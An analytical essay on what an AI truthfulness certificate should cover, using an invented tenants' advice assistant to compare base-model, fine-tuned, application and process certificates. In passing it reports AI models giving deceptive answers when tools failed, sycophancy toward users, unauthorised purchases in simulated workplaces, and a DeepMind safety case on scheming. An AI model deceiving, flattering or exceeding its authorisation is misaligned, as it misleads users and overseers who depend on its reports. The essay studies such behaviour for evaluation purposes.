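# What Unit an AI Truthfulness Certificate Should Cover

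## What a truthfulness certificate says and what it can be attached to

A truthfulness certificate is an independent body's signed statement that a named AI product, tested under stated conditions, keeps its falsehoods below a set limit. These products are mostly chatbots and other software built on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on large collections of it. They answer questions on nearly any subject, and some of the answers are wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by an international panel of experts, lists false information among the remaining faults of systems that now match experts on many standard tests. People usually want a third party to check a product and vouch for it because someone who asks a chatbot about a lease or a medicine often cannot tell when the answer is wrong.

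The proposal goes back to *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), which suggested that certification bodies assess AI systems before release and adjudication bodies rule on disputed statements afterwards. Its standard case, from the time of GPT-3, is one developer making one system. For many commercial chatbots today, one company trains a general model, and another adapts it, adds instructions and documents, and releases the result under its own name. A certifier therefore has to decide what the certificate covers, such as the general model or the finished chatbot. What it covers is called the unit of certification, and this choice determines most of what a reader can safely infer from the certificate.

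In an invented example, a small firm runs an advice assistant for tenants, who type in questions about rent, deposits and eviction. The firm took a large developer's general model, trained it further on questions and answers about housing law, wrote standing instructions for it, and connected a library of statutes that the assistant searches before it answers. The firm's certificate states that the assistant's falsehood rate is 2% or less.

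### What counts as a falsehood

A certifier that sets a limit of 2% must first define what counts toward it. Nobody has a complete list of truths to check against, so Evans and colleagues count negligent falsehoods, which are statements that contemporary AI systems should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Evaluators first decide whether a statement is unacceptably likely to be false, using everything now known, including evidence that emerged after the system made it. They then ask whether a contemporary system could have known better with the information available at the time. They don't excuse a system for being weak, because that would give companies a reason to deploy weak systems.

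Suppose the law gives tenants two months' notice and the assistant tells someone to expect one. The mistake is negligent if the statute is in the assistant's library, but innocent if a court changed the rule that morning and nobody had yet reported it. The case is harder if the firm forgot to update the library. Evans and colleagues think an owner is plausibly responsible for information it should have supplied, just as if the system had stated the falsehood "knowingly". So a falsehood can count against the product even if the language model has no defect.

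Evaluators could establish what a contemporary system should have known by putting other systems with a similar purpose in the same situation and seeing whether nearly all of them do better. Alternatively, evaluators and a benchmark group of AI systems could each score a statement for accuracy, and the evaluators would call it negligent if both scores fell below a threshold. Under either method, the standard rises as the comparison systems improve, so an unchanged assistant could pass one year and fail the next. This is a reason for certificates to expire even if the product hasn't changed.

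Evans and colleagues distinguish a truthful AI system, which states (almost) only what is true, from an honest one, which states only what it believes. They prefer truthfulness as a standard because a certifier can check whether a statement is true without first working out what, if anything, the system believes.

The falsehood rate is the share of statements or answers that are negligent falsehoods, measured on a stated set of questions. Evans and colleagues list several possible denominators, including claims, words, questions and conversations, and the choice affects how strict a limit is. Suppose each of the assistant's answers contains ten claims. A limit of 2% per claim allows twenty false claims in a hundred answers, so as many as twenty answers could contain a falsehood, while a limit of 2% per answer allows only two. Evans and colleagues also point out that dividing by claims rewards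 developers for padding their products' answers with obvious truths. In the tenants' case, the certifier counts answers, and an answer fails if it contains even one negligent falsehood.

Even a well-chosen falsehood rate is an average, so a wrong address for the housing office counts as much as a wrong deadline for contesting an eviction. Evans and colleagues suggest giving severe falsehoods extra weight, or searching directly for the worst ones. They also note that a system that makes no statements is trivially truthful. An assistant that refused every question would have a falsehood rate of zero, so a sensible certifier would also record how often the product declined to answer.

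### The parts of a certificate

Certifiers of ordinary products already have rules for certification documents. The main ones are in the international standard ISO/IEC 17065, which the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) reproduces in a checklist. The documents must identify the certification body, its client, the date, the scope and any expiry date, and a responsible person must sign or otherwise authorise them. The scope is the most important of these items. *Scope of certification*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency (ERA), gives the standard's definition of scope, which covers the product, process or service, the certification scheme, and the dated standard that the product meets.

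That definition combines what a certificate is about with what it claims. *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. In the scheme, a certification authority names a target and a property and specifies the evidence needed to show that the target has the property. An accredited laboratory collects the evidence, and the authority signs the certificate if the evidence supports the property. For truthfulness, it is convenient to divide a certificate into five parts.

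| Part | In the tenants' case |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most 2% of answers contain a negligent falsehood |
| Unit | Undecided: the large developer's model, the firm's version of it, the finished assistant, or the firm's way of working |
| Test conditions | The questions, the judges, the test date, and every version and setting in place that day |
| Period of validity | A date of issue and a date of expiry |
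| Signing body | A certifier independent of both companies |

People tend to drop the test conditions when they repeat a result. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) compares a score to a calibrated instrument, which should travel with its calibration certificate. The paper's proposed certificate is signed, dated and machine-readable, and it identifies the model, the underlying software version, the dataset and the test sample. The worked example has a score of 0.808, with a 95% interval from 0.768 to 0.847, and recalibration is due ninety days after issue. A buyer can accept the product if their threshold lies below the whole interval. If the threshold falls inside the interval, the sample was too small to decide and the case needs a closer look.

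The same thing happens with a limit of 2%. A certifier who puts 1,000 questions to the assistant and finds 20 spoiled answers has measured a rate of 2%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from a little over 1% to about 3%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 2%, the certifier needs 149 questions with no spoiled answers, or a little over 500 with no more than five. Stricter limits require more questions. Evans and colleagues observe that testing for a rate of one in a thousand takes at least thousands of inputs, too many for people to judge by hand.

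This arithmetic depends on the test questions resembling the ones tenants ask. Evans and colleagues see achieving that resemblance and testing efficiently as the two big challenges in measuring an average rate, and they think the two goals conflict. Automated testers make a large test practical, but if they behave differently from people, a system could be truthful during certification and lie to its users later.

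### The layers of an AI product and who controls them

In Evans and colleagues' account, a developer produces the system and a certifier evaluates it before deployment. A principal decides where to use it and may set its objectives, and a user talks to it. One organisation can fill several roles, and the tenants' firm is both principal and developer. But the large developer also counts as a developer, and it may not know the assistant exists. The certifier therefore has to deal with two companies, one of which has no particular reason to cooperate.

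This matters because Evans and colleagues, in comparing certification with adjudication, say the key institutional requirement for certification is an ability to guarantee that the deployed system is the same as the certified one. With two companies involved, whether the system stays the same depends on what each of them can change. A later section takes up the harder problem of how a tenant could check from the outside that the two systems match.

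The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes building a general-purpose system in stages, which different developers sometimes carry out. In pretraining, a developer feeds a model huge amounts of varied data for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet much of an assistant. In post-training, the developer makes it one by training it on example answers, then rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct. The report also counts fine-tuning for a special field, such as radiology, as post-training. For the tenants' assistant, it helps to separate general instruction training from fine-tuning, because the large developer does the first and the firm does the second, on housing law.

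The model is only one part of the product. The report gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. It also mentions the arrangement in the tenants' case, where one company's customer-service chatbot runs on another company's system. There, the large developer keeps the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on its own servers, and the firm's assistant sends each question to those servers over the internet.

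| Layer | What goes into it | Who controls it in the tenants' case |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Very large amounts of text and computing power | The large developer |
| Instruction training | Example answers, human preferences, checkable exercises | The large developer |
| Fine-tuning | Questions and answers on housing law | The firm, within the options that the large developer offers |
| System prompt | Standing instructions placed before every conversation | The firm |
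| Retrieval | The library of statutes, and the search that picks passages from it | The firm |
| Hosting | The servers, the model version running on them, some of the settings | The large developer |

Other products divide control differently. If a firm downloads an open-weights model and runs it on its own machines, nobody else can replace the model. Researchers also divide AI systems into parts differently. Bena and colleagues use three stages (pre-training, adaptation and inference), and they put prompting and fine-tuning in adaptation, and retrieval and filters in inference. They also note that outsiders cannot see the details of how closed models were pre-trained, so a certifier may have to treat the bottom layers as a black box.

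Here, "base model" means the general model that a developer releases and others build on, instruction training included. A derivative is what someone makes by training that model further, and the application is the finished product with its prompt, library, tools and settings. Engineers often use "base model" more narrowly, for the stage before instruction training. For the open models in *Olmo 3* (2025), "Base" comes out of pretraining and "Instruct" comes out of the later fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes the way models read out what they represent, likewise compares each "base model" with its final post-trained version.

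The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the work of a group of academics, certifiers and companies convened from Toronto, found no well-developed map of which company is responsible for which layer of an AI product. An auditor who wanted to verify a claim about a particular product could not look up whom to ask.

### Certifying products and certifying organisations

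A certificate can cover an organisation as well as a product. The Schwartz Reisman Institute defines certification as an independent body's attestation that an organisation, or its personnel, systems or products, meets specified requirements. The best-known certificate for organisations is ISO 9001, which covers quality management. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, by the IAF (the international association of accreditation bodies) and ISO (the standard's publisher), explains that the standard sets requirements for an organisation's management system, not its products. A certified company should be able to deliver conforming products consistently, but the certificate does not mean that its products are certified.

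AI has an equivalent in ISO/IEC 42001, which dates from December 2023. According to the think tank CEPA, the standard requires companies to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. ISO does not issue certificates itself; private bodies do the audits. The UK's accreditation service authorised the British Standards Institution (BSI) to certify companies against the standard in January 2026. Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft hold certificates for parts of their operations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that the certificate attests a documented and audited process for handling AI risks, not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair.

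The rules for certifiers make the same distinction between a management system and a product. ISO (2025) publishes these rules as ISO/IEC 42006, and NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from India's accreditation board, reproduces many of the clauses. Every certificate for an AI management system must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, and the certified company may not put the certifier's mark on a product or its packaging. If the tenants' firm earned an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it still could not display the mark on the assistant as if the assistant had passed a test.

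The two kinds of certificate can be used together. BSI's *Conformity assessment requirements for bodies certifying products processes and services* mentions product schemes that also assess a supplier's quality management. For AI, *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends joint evaluations that end in two certificates, one for the management system and one for the product.

No body appears to issue a certificate for truthfulness alone as of December 2026, though a small scheme could exist without much publicity. The nearest product mark is probably BSI's AI Performance Mark of Trust. BSI's *iVolution is one of first globally to earn an AI Performance Mark* (2026) reports that BSI checked the accuracy of a client's reported figures. Those figures covered robustness, bias and classification, but not falsehoods. Accurate figures can also show poor performance, whereas a truthfulness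 certificate sets a limit on falsehoods. IEEE, the engineers' association, runs CertifAIEd, a programme that assesses AI systems against ethical criteria. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) lists it among the few independent schemes in its area. Some newer schemes test whole applications for several things, including hallucination, which means fluent invention.

### Four candidates for the unit

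The certifier of the tenants' assistant could certify any of four things. It could certify the base model by testing the large developer's general model, unmodified, on housing questions. Any number of firms could then cite the result, although no tenant uses that model on its own. It could certify the derivative, the version that the firm trained further, and test it without a prompt or library. Or it could certify the application by questioning the assistant as a tenant would, with every layer in place. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), a general case for independent certification, favours evaluation at this level, covering deployed systems and the settings where people use them.

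The last unit a certificate could cover is the firm's process. The certifier would check whether the firm tests each new version on housing questions before release, how quickly it updates the library when the law changes, and who reads the complaints. The 2% figure would mean something different here than in the other certificates, because the certifier could attest at most that the firm has a working procedure for staying under 2%.

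The same mistake can affect these certificates differently. Suppose Parliament lengthens the notice period, the firm is late in updating its library, and the assistant gives tenants the old rule for a month. A certificate for the base model or the derivative would still be valid, because neither contains the library. The application's certificate would be in doubt as soon as wrong answers exceeded 2%. The process certificate might remain valid if the firm had a sound updating procedure and this was a rare lapse, but it would not help the tenants who relied on the old rule.

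## Certifying the base model

The base model is the cheapest of the four units to certify, because one test could serve every firm that builds on it. The tenants' assistant runs on a large developer's general model, as do many unrelated products. If a certifier could vouch for that model's truthfulness, the firm behind the assistant would only have to check what it had added. Whether this works depends on how much of a product's truthfulness comes from the model.

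### The argument for certifying the shared part

The argument for certifying the base model starts from the fact that a few developers supply the models for a great many applications. Suppose a thousand firms build on one model, and each pays for a test of about 500 questions, roughly the number needed to support a 2% limit. Someone then has to judge half a million answers, and will see many of the same mistakes repeatedly, when a single test of the shared model would find them once.

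Engineers have a second reason to look at shared parts, because one underlying fault can make several systems fail at nearly the same time. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes these common cause failures and points out that a product and the safeguard that monitors it may both be adaptations of one general model, so the model's limitations could affect both. The tenants' firm might add a second program to check the assistant's answers against the statutes. If both run on the same model and it misreads a clause about notice periods, the checker may approve the mistake.

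The next premise is that only the developer controls the training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the testing report published with the model, describes some of what a developer can do in training. OpenAI trained its models to browse the web well and, because many customers' queries don't use browsing, to make fewer errors from memory alone. It also gave the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. A firm that rents the model can write instructions and supply documents, but it can't repeat that training, even if the developer lets it do some fine-tuning.

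The last premise is that some traits carry over with the weights into every product. The most likely candidates are what the model knows, whether it admits that it doesn't know, and whether it gives way when a user insists on something false. OpenAI's figures show that training can change the last two a great deal. When the browsing tool was broken, the older model o3 gave a deceptive answer 61% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 11%. When OpenAI asked about charts after removing the images, the rates were 87% and 9%.

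Giving way is part of what researchers call sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o for sycophancy and changed the system prompt of the version that stayed in use. OpenAI says system prompts are easy to modify but have a more limited effect than further training, so it trained GPT-5 directly against sycophancy. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, the fast model in the GPT-5 family.

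These comparisons are between one model and its successor, so they support the claim that developers can shape such traits. They are weaker evidence that a trait survives whatever a customer adds to the model. OpenAI's later results are mixed on this point. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of models in simulated workplaces, with and without a written policy on when to ask for the user's approval. With the policy, the share of cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. These tests measured actions, not statements, but a certifier has no obvious reason to expect truthfulness to be more uniform.

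### Whether safety is a property of a model

People who work on AI safety have already debated whether a model is the right thing to assess. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, safety questions can't be asked or answered about a model alone. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click, while the harm is in the linked web page, which the model has no access to. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by also refusing to write ordinary ones, including a great deal of marketing.

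Others take a similar view on engineering grounds. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that claims about the safety of software mean nothing without the context in which it operates. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a more practical reason. Prompts, retrieved documents, tools and the way people work with a system shape a model's behaviour so strongly that an assessor can't separate the model's safety from them.

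Narayanan and Kapoor's essay drew the reply that safety is sometimes a model property, meaning that intervening on the model is sometimes the right choice. On this view, other problems call for changes to the system or to how people use it, and deciding where to intervene takes skill, so a blanket rule in either direction is unhelpful. The two positions are closer than the essay's title suggests, because Narayanan and Kapoor also exempt material that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and they don't think testing models is useless.

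The reply is about where to fix a problem, but a certificate concerns where to measure it, and the two places can differ. Training is probably the best place to teach a model to admit that it couldn't open a document. But to find out whether the tenants' assistant admits this to a tenant, the certifier has to break the assistant's link to the statute library and ask it a question.

McDermid and colleagues try to connect downstream and upstream safety. They use "downstream safety" to mean the traditional engineering practice of assessing a product where people use it. For example, a humanoid robot poses different dangers in a care home, where it handles frail people, than in a factory, where the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff. Upstream safety is the newer work on general models, which mostly tests capabilities without a particular use in mind.

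Engineers can assess a part before they know where it will be used. The car industry's standard ISO 26262 calls such a part a "safety element out of context". One of the three helped advise on an electric motor of this kind, and they report that the method is difficult. A carmaker might fit one motor to each wheel, one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or motors at the rear only. The assessor has to analyse every arrangement a customer might choose, which is more work than analysing one actual car. A general language model could be deployed in far more arrangements than a motor.

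McDermid and colleagues still propose that model developers pass on what they learn about how their models fail, so that downstream assessors can use it to decide what to look for. In their sketch of a complete safety argument, a section on the general-purpose model sits beneath sections on the specific purpose and on the whole system. They put retrieval in the section on the specific purpose because the retrieved documents are meant to make the model accurate for one job.

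An assessor who does certify a model has to say what "model" covers. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) that one of its models was unable to scheme against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that the company didn't make clear whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its long-term memory, tools and guardrails. A truthfulness certificate with the same ambiguity could easily mislead the tenants' firm into assuming that the 2% figure covered a search tool it hadn't bought.

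### How much of this applies to truthfulness

The phishing example is much weaker when the question is whether a statement is true. Whether an email is harmful depends on who sends it and what the link leads to, but the sentence "your landlord must give you two months' notice" is true or false regardless of who asked for it or what they plan to do with it. Falsehoods are more like the exceptions that Narayanan and Kapoor allow, in that the fault is already in the output.

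Narayanan and Kapoor come close to saying so. They exclude from their argument the harm people suffer from relying on flawed models for legal or medical advice, and add that for such harms "studying models makes sense". They cite an investigation by the AI Democracy Projects, which found that most models often answered questions about an election incorrectly. The tenants' assistant gives legal advice, so it is one of the cases they exclude.

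In some cases, whether an answer is true depends on context. Telling a tenant that the notice period is two months may be correct in one country and wrong in its neighbour. If neither the tenant nor the system prompt mentions the country, the model lacks information it needs, as with the phishing email. A careful model would ask, or would state which country's law it was describing, and a certifier can test for that. A model that does neither could be accurate in an assistant whose instructions name the country but inaccurate in one whose instructions don't.

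Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that true information can mislead. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading social media posts had about fifty times the effect of false ones. Counting falsehoods would not detect such posts, whatever unit the certificate covered, so this limitation of truthfulness as a standard gives no reason to prefer the application over the base model.

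They also think people keep treating safety as a model property because it would be convenient, since companies could tell whether a model was safe to release and everyone would know whom to blame. A certificate for the base model would be convenient in the same way, but a tenant could still miss the deadline. If the tenant complained, the tenants' firm could point to the large developer's certificate, the developer could reply that it had never certified the firm's library, and both would be right.

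The electric motor is the best of these analogies for a language model. The different wheel arrangements correspond to the range of questions that different products receive.

### A falsehood rate needs a set of questions

Suppose a model gives a false answer to 1% of common questions and 10% of obscure ones. If nine questions in ten are common, its falsehood rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%, and it passes a 2% limit. If half the questions are obscure, the same model's rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10%, or 5.5%, and it fails. It passes only if obscure questions make up no more than one in nine.

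The model's falsehood rate is undefined until someone specifies the questions. The choice of questions can also reverse a comparison between two models. For example, a second model might err on 2% of common questions and 3% of obscure ones.

| Share of obscure questions | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 2.5% |

A certifier who used the mix in the top row would certify the first model and reject the second. That decision would suit a firm whose customers ask mostly ordinary questions, but it might not suit a tenants' advice line. People tend to seek advice when their case is unusual, and the second model makes fewer mistakes once more than one in eight questions are obscure.

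One remedy is to publish a rate for each kind of question and let every firm apply its own mix. A weighted average never exceeds its largest component, so a model that stays under 2% in every category stays under 2% on any mix of those categories. That claim would be valuable in a certificate because it would hold even for firms the certifier has never met, as long as their questions resembled the ones in the test. But each category needs its own run of at least 149 questions without a false answer, so ten categories need at least 1,490. A model with a true rate of only 0.5% would pass a 149-question run less than half the time, so in practice the test would have to be several times larger.

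Questions within a category also vary in difficulty. "Housing law" covers both the standard deposit rules and the rights of someone who rents a houseboat. If a firm's housing questions are harder than the certifier's, its error rate will be higher than the certificate suggests, even though it chose the right category.

A certifier can instead take the mix from real conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes one such method, called deployment simulation. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and counted the replies that broke its content rules. The method could forecast events as rare as 8.6 harassment violations in 100,000 turns. When OpenAI checked it against an existing model's record, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.2, so a forecast of 2% might mean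 an actual rate anywhere from about 1.7% to 2.4%.

OpenAI reports this for forbidden content but not for falsehoods, which are harder to label automatically. The method also covers only the mix of conversations that the developer's own users produce. OpenAI's conversations came from ChatGPT users who allow it to use their data, so a rate based on them would describe ChatGPT. The tenants' firm has the logs that matter for tenants, and the certifier of the base model would have no particular reason to ask for them.

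### The same models under different conditions

Published results show how much one model's figure can vary between tests. For its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI tested gpt-5-thinking on several sets of questions, some with browsing off. LongFact asks for detailed explanations of concepts or objects, FActScore asks for biographies of notable people, and SimpleQA asks short factual questions with short answers. OpenAI also used prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on. The table draws on two of the card's charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, and on its SimpleQA results.

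| Questions put to gpt-5-thinking | Web | What OpenAI counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | Off | False claims | 1.1% |
| LongFact, objects | Off | False claims | 1.4% |
| FActScore, biographies | Off | False claims | 3.7% |
| Typical ChatGPT prompts | On | Claims with any error | 4.5% |
| Typical ChatGPT prompts | On | Answers with a major error | 4.8% |
| SimpleQA | Off | Wrong answers | 40% |

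Without web access, the model's rate was about 1% on LongFact and 40% on SimpleQA. Part of the gap comes from the unit of counting, since a long explanation contains many easy claims and a SimpleQA answer contains one hard one. The rate was also higher on ChatGPT prompts with web access than on LongFact without it. Browsing probably didn't make the model worse. The questions and the judging also differed, and those differences affected the rates in this table more than browsing did.

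The judge adds its own uncertainty. For the ChatGPT prompts, OpenAI used another language model with web access to find errors, and people who checked the same claims agreed with it 75% of the time. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the automated judge tended to be better than the people at spotting errors. That is encouraging for comparisons between models. But a certifier applying a 2% limit needs to know how often the judge is wrong, and a 25% disagreement rate is large compared with that limit.

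A developer's product name can cover a mix of models. In ChatGPT, "GPT-5" was a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each question, and OpenAI continuously trained the router on users' behaviour. On ChatGPT prompts, 11.6% of the fast model's answers had a major error, against 4.8% for the reasoning model. If the router sent half the questions to each, the combined rate would be 8.2%, and if it sent nine in ten to the fast model, nearly 11%. A certificate for "GPT-5" would have needed to name one of the models or hold the router fixed.

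The best source for comparing many models is probably Google's FACTS suite. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the same 15 models on four tests. The models answer factual questions without outside help (closed-book testing), answer questions with a search tool, write long answers based only on a supplied document, and answer questions about images.

The researchers built the closed-book test from questions that reflect what users want to know and whose answers appear in Wikipedia. To make the test hard, they discarded any question that at least one of five open-weight models could answer. Three people then checked each remaining question, which left 2,104. The search test has 1,884 questions, many of which require several steps, and excludes any that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. A language model graded the answers as correct,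 incorrect or not attempted. The "wrong" columns below show what remains after subtracting the correct and declined answers, so they may include a few that the grader couldn't decide.

| Model | Closed-book: right | Declined | Wrong | With search: right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 22.2% | 83.8% | 4.4% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 1.9% | 34.9% | 63.9% | 12.6% | 23.5% |
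| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 31.0% | 77.7% | 9.1% | 13.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 14.0% | 55.5% | 73.2% | 16.9% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 16.4% | 67.9% | 22.5% | 9.6% |

GPT-5 mini gave by far the fewest correct closed-book answers of the five models, but also the fewest wrong ones, because it declined two-thirds of the questions. A certificate that counts only falsehoods would rank it above Gemini 3 Pro, which answered nearly five times as many questions correctly. Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest share of wrong answers without search and nearly the lowest with it, so a firm that relied on closed-book results to choose a model for a product that searches would have ruled out one of the best options.

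These figures don't isolate the effect of search, because the two tests use different questions. The suite includes one comparison on the same questions, which are two-step questions built from Wikipedia. Gemini models of the time answered 30% of them correctly with search off and 38% with it on. That gain is much smaller than the table might suggest, though two-step questions are demanding. Cheng and colleagues gave every model the same search engine, because performance depends heavily on which one a model uses. Their scores with search therefore describe a model together with that engine.

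The document test matters most for the tenants' assistant, which answers from a library of statutes. On this test, o3 ranked fourteenth of the fifteen models with 36.2%, although it ranked fourth both closed-book and with search. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first with 74.2%, although it ranked second closed-book and thirteenth with search. The margins of error are only about two percentage points, so chance doesn't explain these changes in rank. How well a model recalls facts seems to be a poor guide to how well it stays within a document.

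Models' readiness to decline looks more stable than their accuracy. Between the closed-book and search tests, the rank correlation across the fifteen models is about 0.8 for how often they declined and only about 0.2 for accuracy, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Fifteen models from a handful of developers are a small sample, and the rates of declining changed a lot (GPT-5 mini's fell from 68% of questions to 23%). But the result fits the premise that habits such as admitting ignorance come with the weights more reliably than accuracy does.

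Reasoning time also changes results, and many current models let the customer choose how long the model works before it answers. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI presents performance as a curve across effort levels because it considers a single score less complete. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at very low reasoning settings. A certifier who compared the two only at high effort would have seen a smaller difference than many customers would get.

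OpenAI's GPT-5 card gave error rates for typical ChatGPT prompts, but its more recent cards are less useful to a certifier in this respect. The factuality test in the Astra card uses conversations that users had flagged as containing errors, and OpenAI warns that the resulting rates are much higher than in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, includes the same test under hallucinations. Testing on known failures is a sensible way to see whether a new model improves on an old one, but a certifier can't use it to determine whether either model's error rate stays under 2% in ordinary use.

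The size of an improvement can depend on whether the tester counts single claims or whole answers. The newsletter karozieminski gives an example from OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5. A single claim from GPT-5.5 was about 23% more likely to be right than one from GPT-5.4, but the chance of a mistake somewhere in the answer fell by only 3%, because GPT-5.5 made more claims per answer. Someone who needs one date from the answer therefore benefits much more than someone who relies on all of it.

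### Claims that a base-model certificate could support

The evidence rules out certifying that products built on a given model keep their falsehood rate under 2%, which is the claim buyers would most like to see. The certifier would have to know the questions, documents, search engine and reasoning setting of products that in many cases don't exist yet. A certificate can make a narrower claim about the model under conditions the certifier controls. It might state that a dated version, tested without search or documents at a medium reasoning setting, gave false answers to 3% of a published set of housing questions and declined 12%. The firm could check those figures, compare them with another model's, and reweight them if the certificate broke them down by topic.

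Claims about behaviour are more promising for a certificate that many firms will share. A certifier could measure how often a model invents an answer when its search tool fails, when the document it needs is missing, or when a user presses it to agree with something false. These tests require less knowledge of the final product, and developers can train for them. I still expect firms' instructions to shift the rates, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the certificate should give results with and without a typical system prompt.

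The certificate could also list the faults the certifier found, as McDermid and colleagues propose for safety. If the list shows that the model tends to cite repealed statutes from memory, the tenants' firm knows to ask its assistant about laws that have changed. For a product like this one, the list may be more useful than the model's closed-book error rate, because the assistant also draws on a library. The library could bring its errors well below that rate, or leave them far above it if the model handles documents as poorly as o3 did.

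## Whether a fine-tuned model inherits its base model's certificate

Even a narrow certificate for the base model covers only the version its developer released. The tenants' firm fine-tuned that model on housing law before any tenant used it, and the base model's certifier has never tested the fine-tuned version. The firm would like to keep citing the base model's certificate. Whether it should be allowed to depends on how much such training changes what a model gets wrong.

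### How firms make derivatives

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, which are large tables of numbers, and continues training on a small set of examples, here questions paired with the answers the firm wants. The training program measures the probability the model assigns to each wanted answer, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. The same weights produce the model's answers on every other subject, so nothing in the procedure confines the change to housing law.

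Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory, so many firms instead use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small add-on tables beside them. If W is one of the original tables, the adapted model computes with W + s × BA, where B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and s is a fixed scaling number. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The firm can keep the add-on tables in a small file and attach or detach them.

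Merging takes even less compute than fine-tuning because it averages the corresponding weights of several derivatives of one base model, without further training. A merged model can have one parent with a certificate and another without, so any rule for inheriting certificates must specify which parent counts.

Anyone can download derivatives of a base model from public hubs. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) audits some of them and lists versions for coding, security work and calling other software, as well as some whose makers deliberately removed the model's refusals. Organisations may reuse these models without repeating the base developer's safety training.

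### Three possible rules

Under default inheritance, a fine-tuned model keeps its base model's certificate until someone shows that the fine-tuning made it less truthful. Under automatic lapse, the certificate stops applying as soon as anyone fine-tunes the model, for whatever purpose. Under inheritance on evidence, the fine-tuned model starts without a certificate, and its maker can take over the base model's by showing in an agreed comparison that the two models are about equally truthful.

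The rules differ mainly in who has to find out whether the fine-tuned model got worse. Default inheritance leaves that to users, competitors and journalists, while the other two rules leave it to the firm. So default inheritance is reasonable only if fine-tuning rarely does damage or the damage is easy to notice.

### Training a model to sound friendlier

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*, tested whether changing a model's tone, seemingly the most harmless kind of fine-tuning, is in fact harmless. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT replies, taken from 1,617 conversations with people, in a warmer style. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the rewriting instructions, which required GPT-4o to preserve all factual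 details. Ibrahim and colleagues then fine-tuned four open models with between 8 and 70 billion weights on the rewritten replies. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on them through OpenAI's paid service, much as the tenants' firm might.

They compared each model with its warm version after two epochs, using questions with checkable answers.

| Test | Subject | Average rise in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 8.6 points |
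| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 points |

After adjusting for model and test, the average rise in errors on plain questions was an estimated 7.4 percentage points, below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the abstract. Errors rose by about 60% relative to the original models. If a similar relative rise held at low error rates, a base model would need a falsehood rate of about 1.25% or less for its warm fine-tuned version to stay under 2%.

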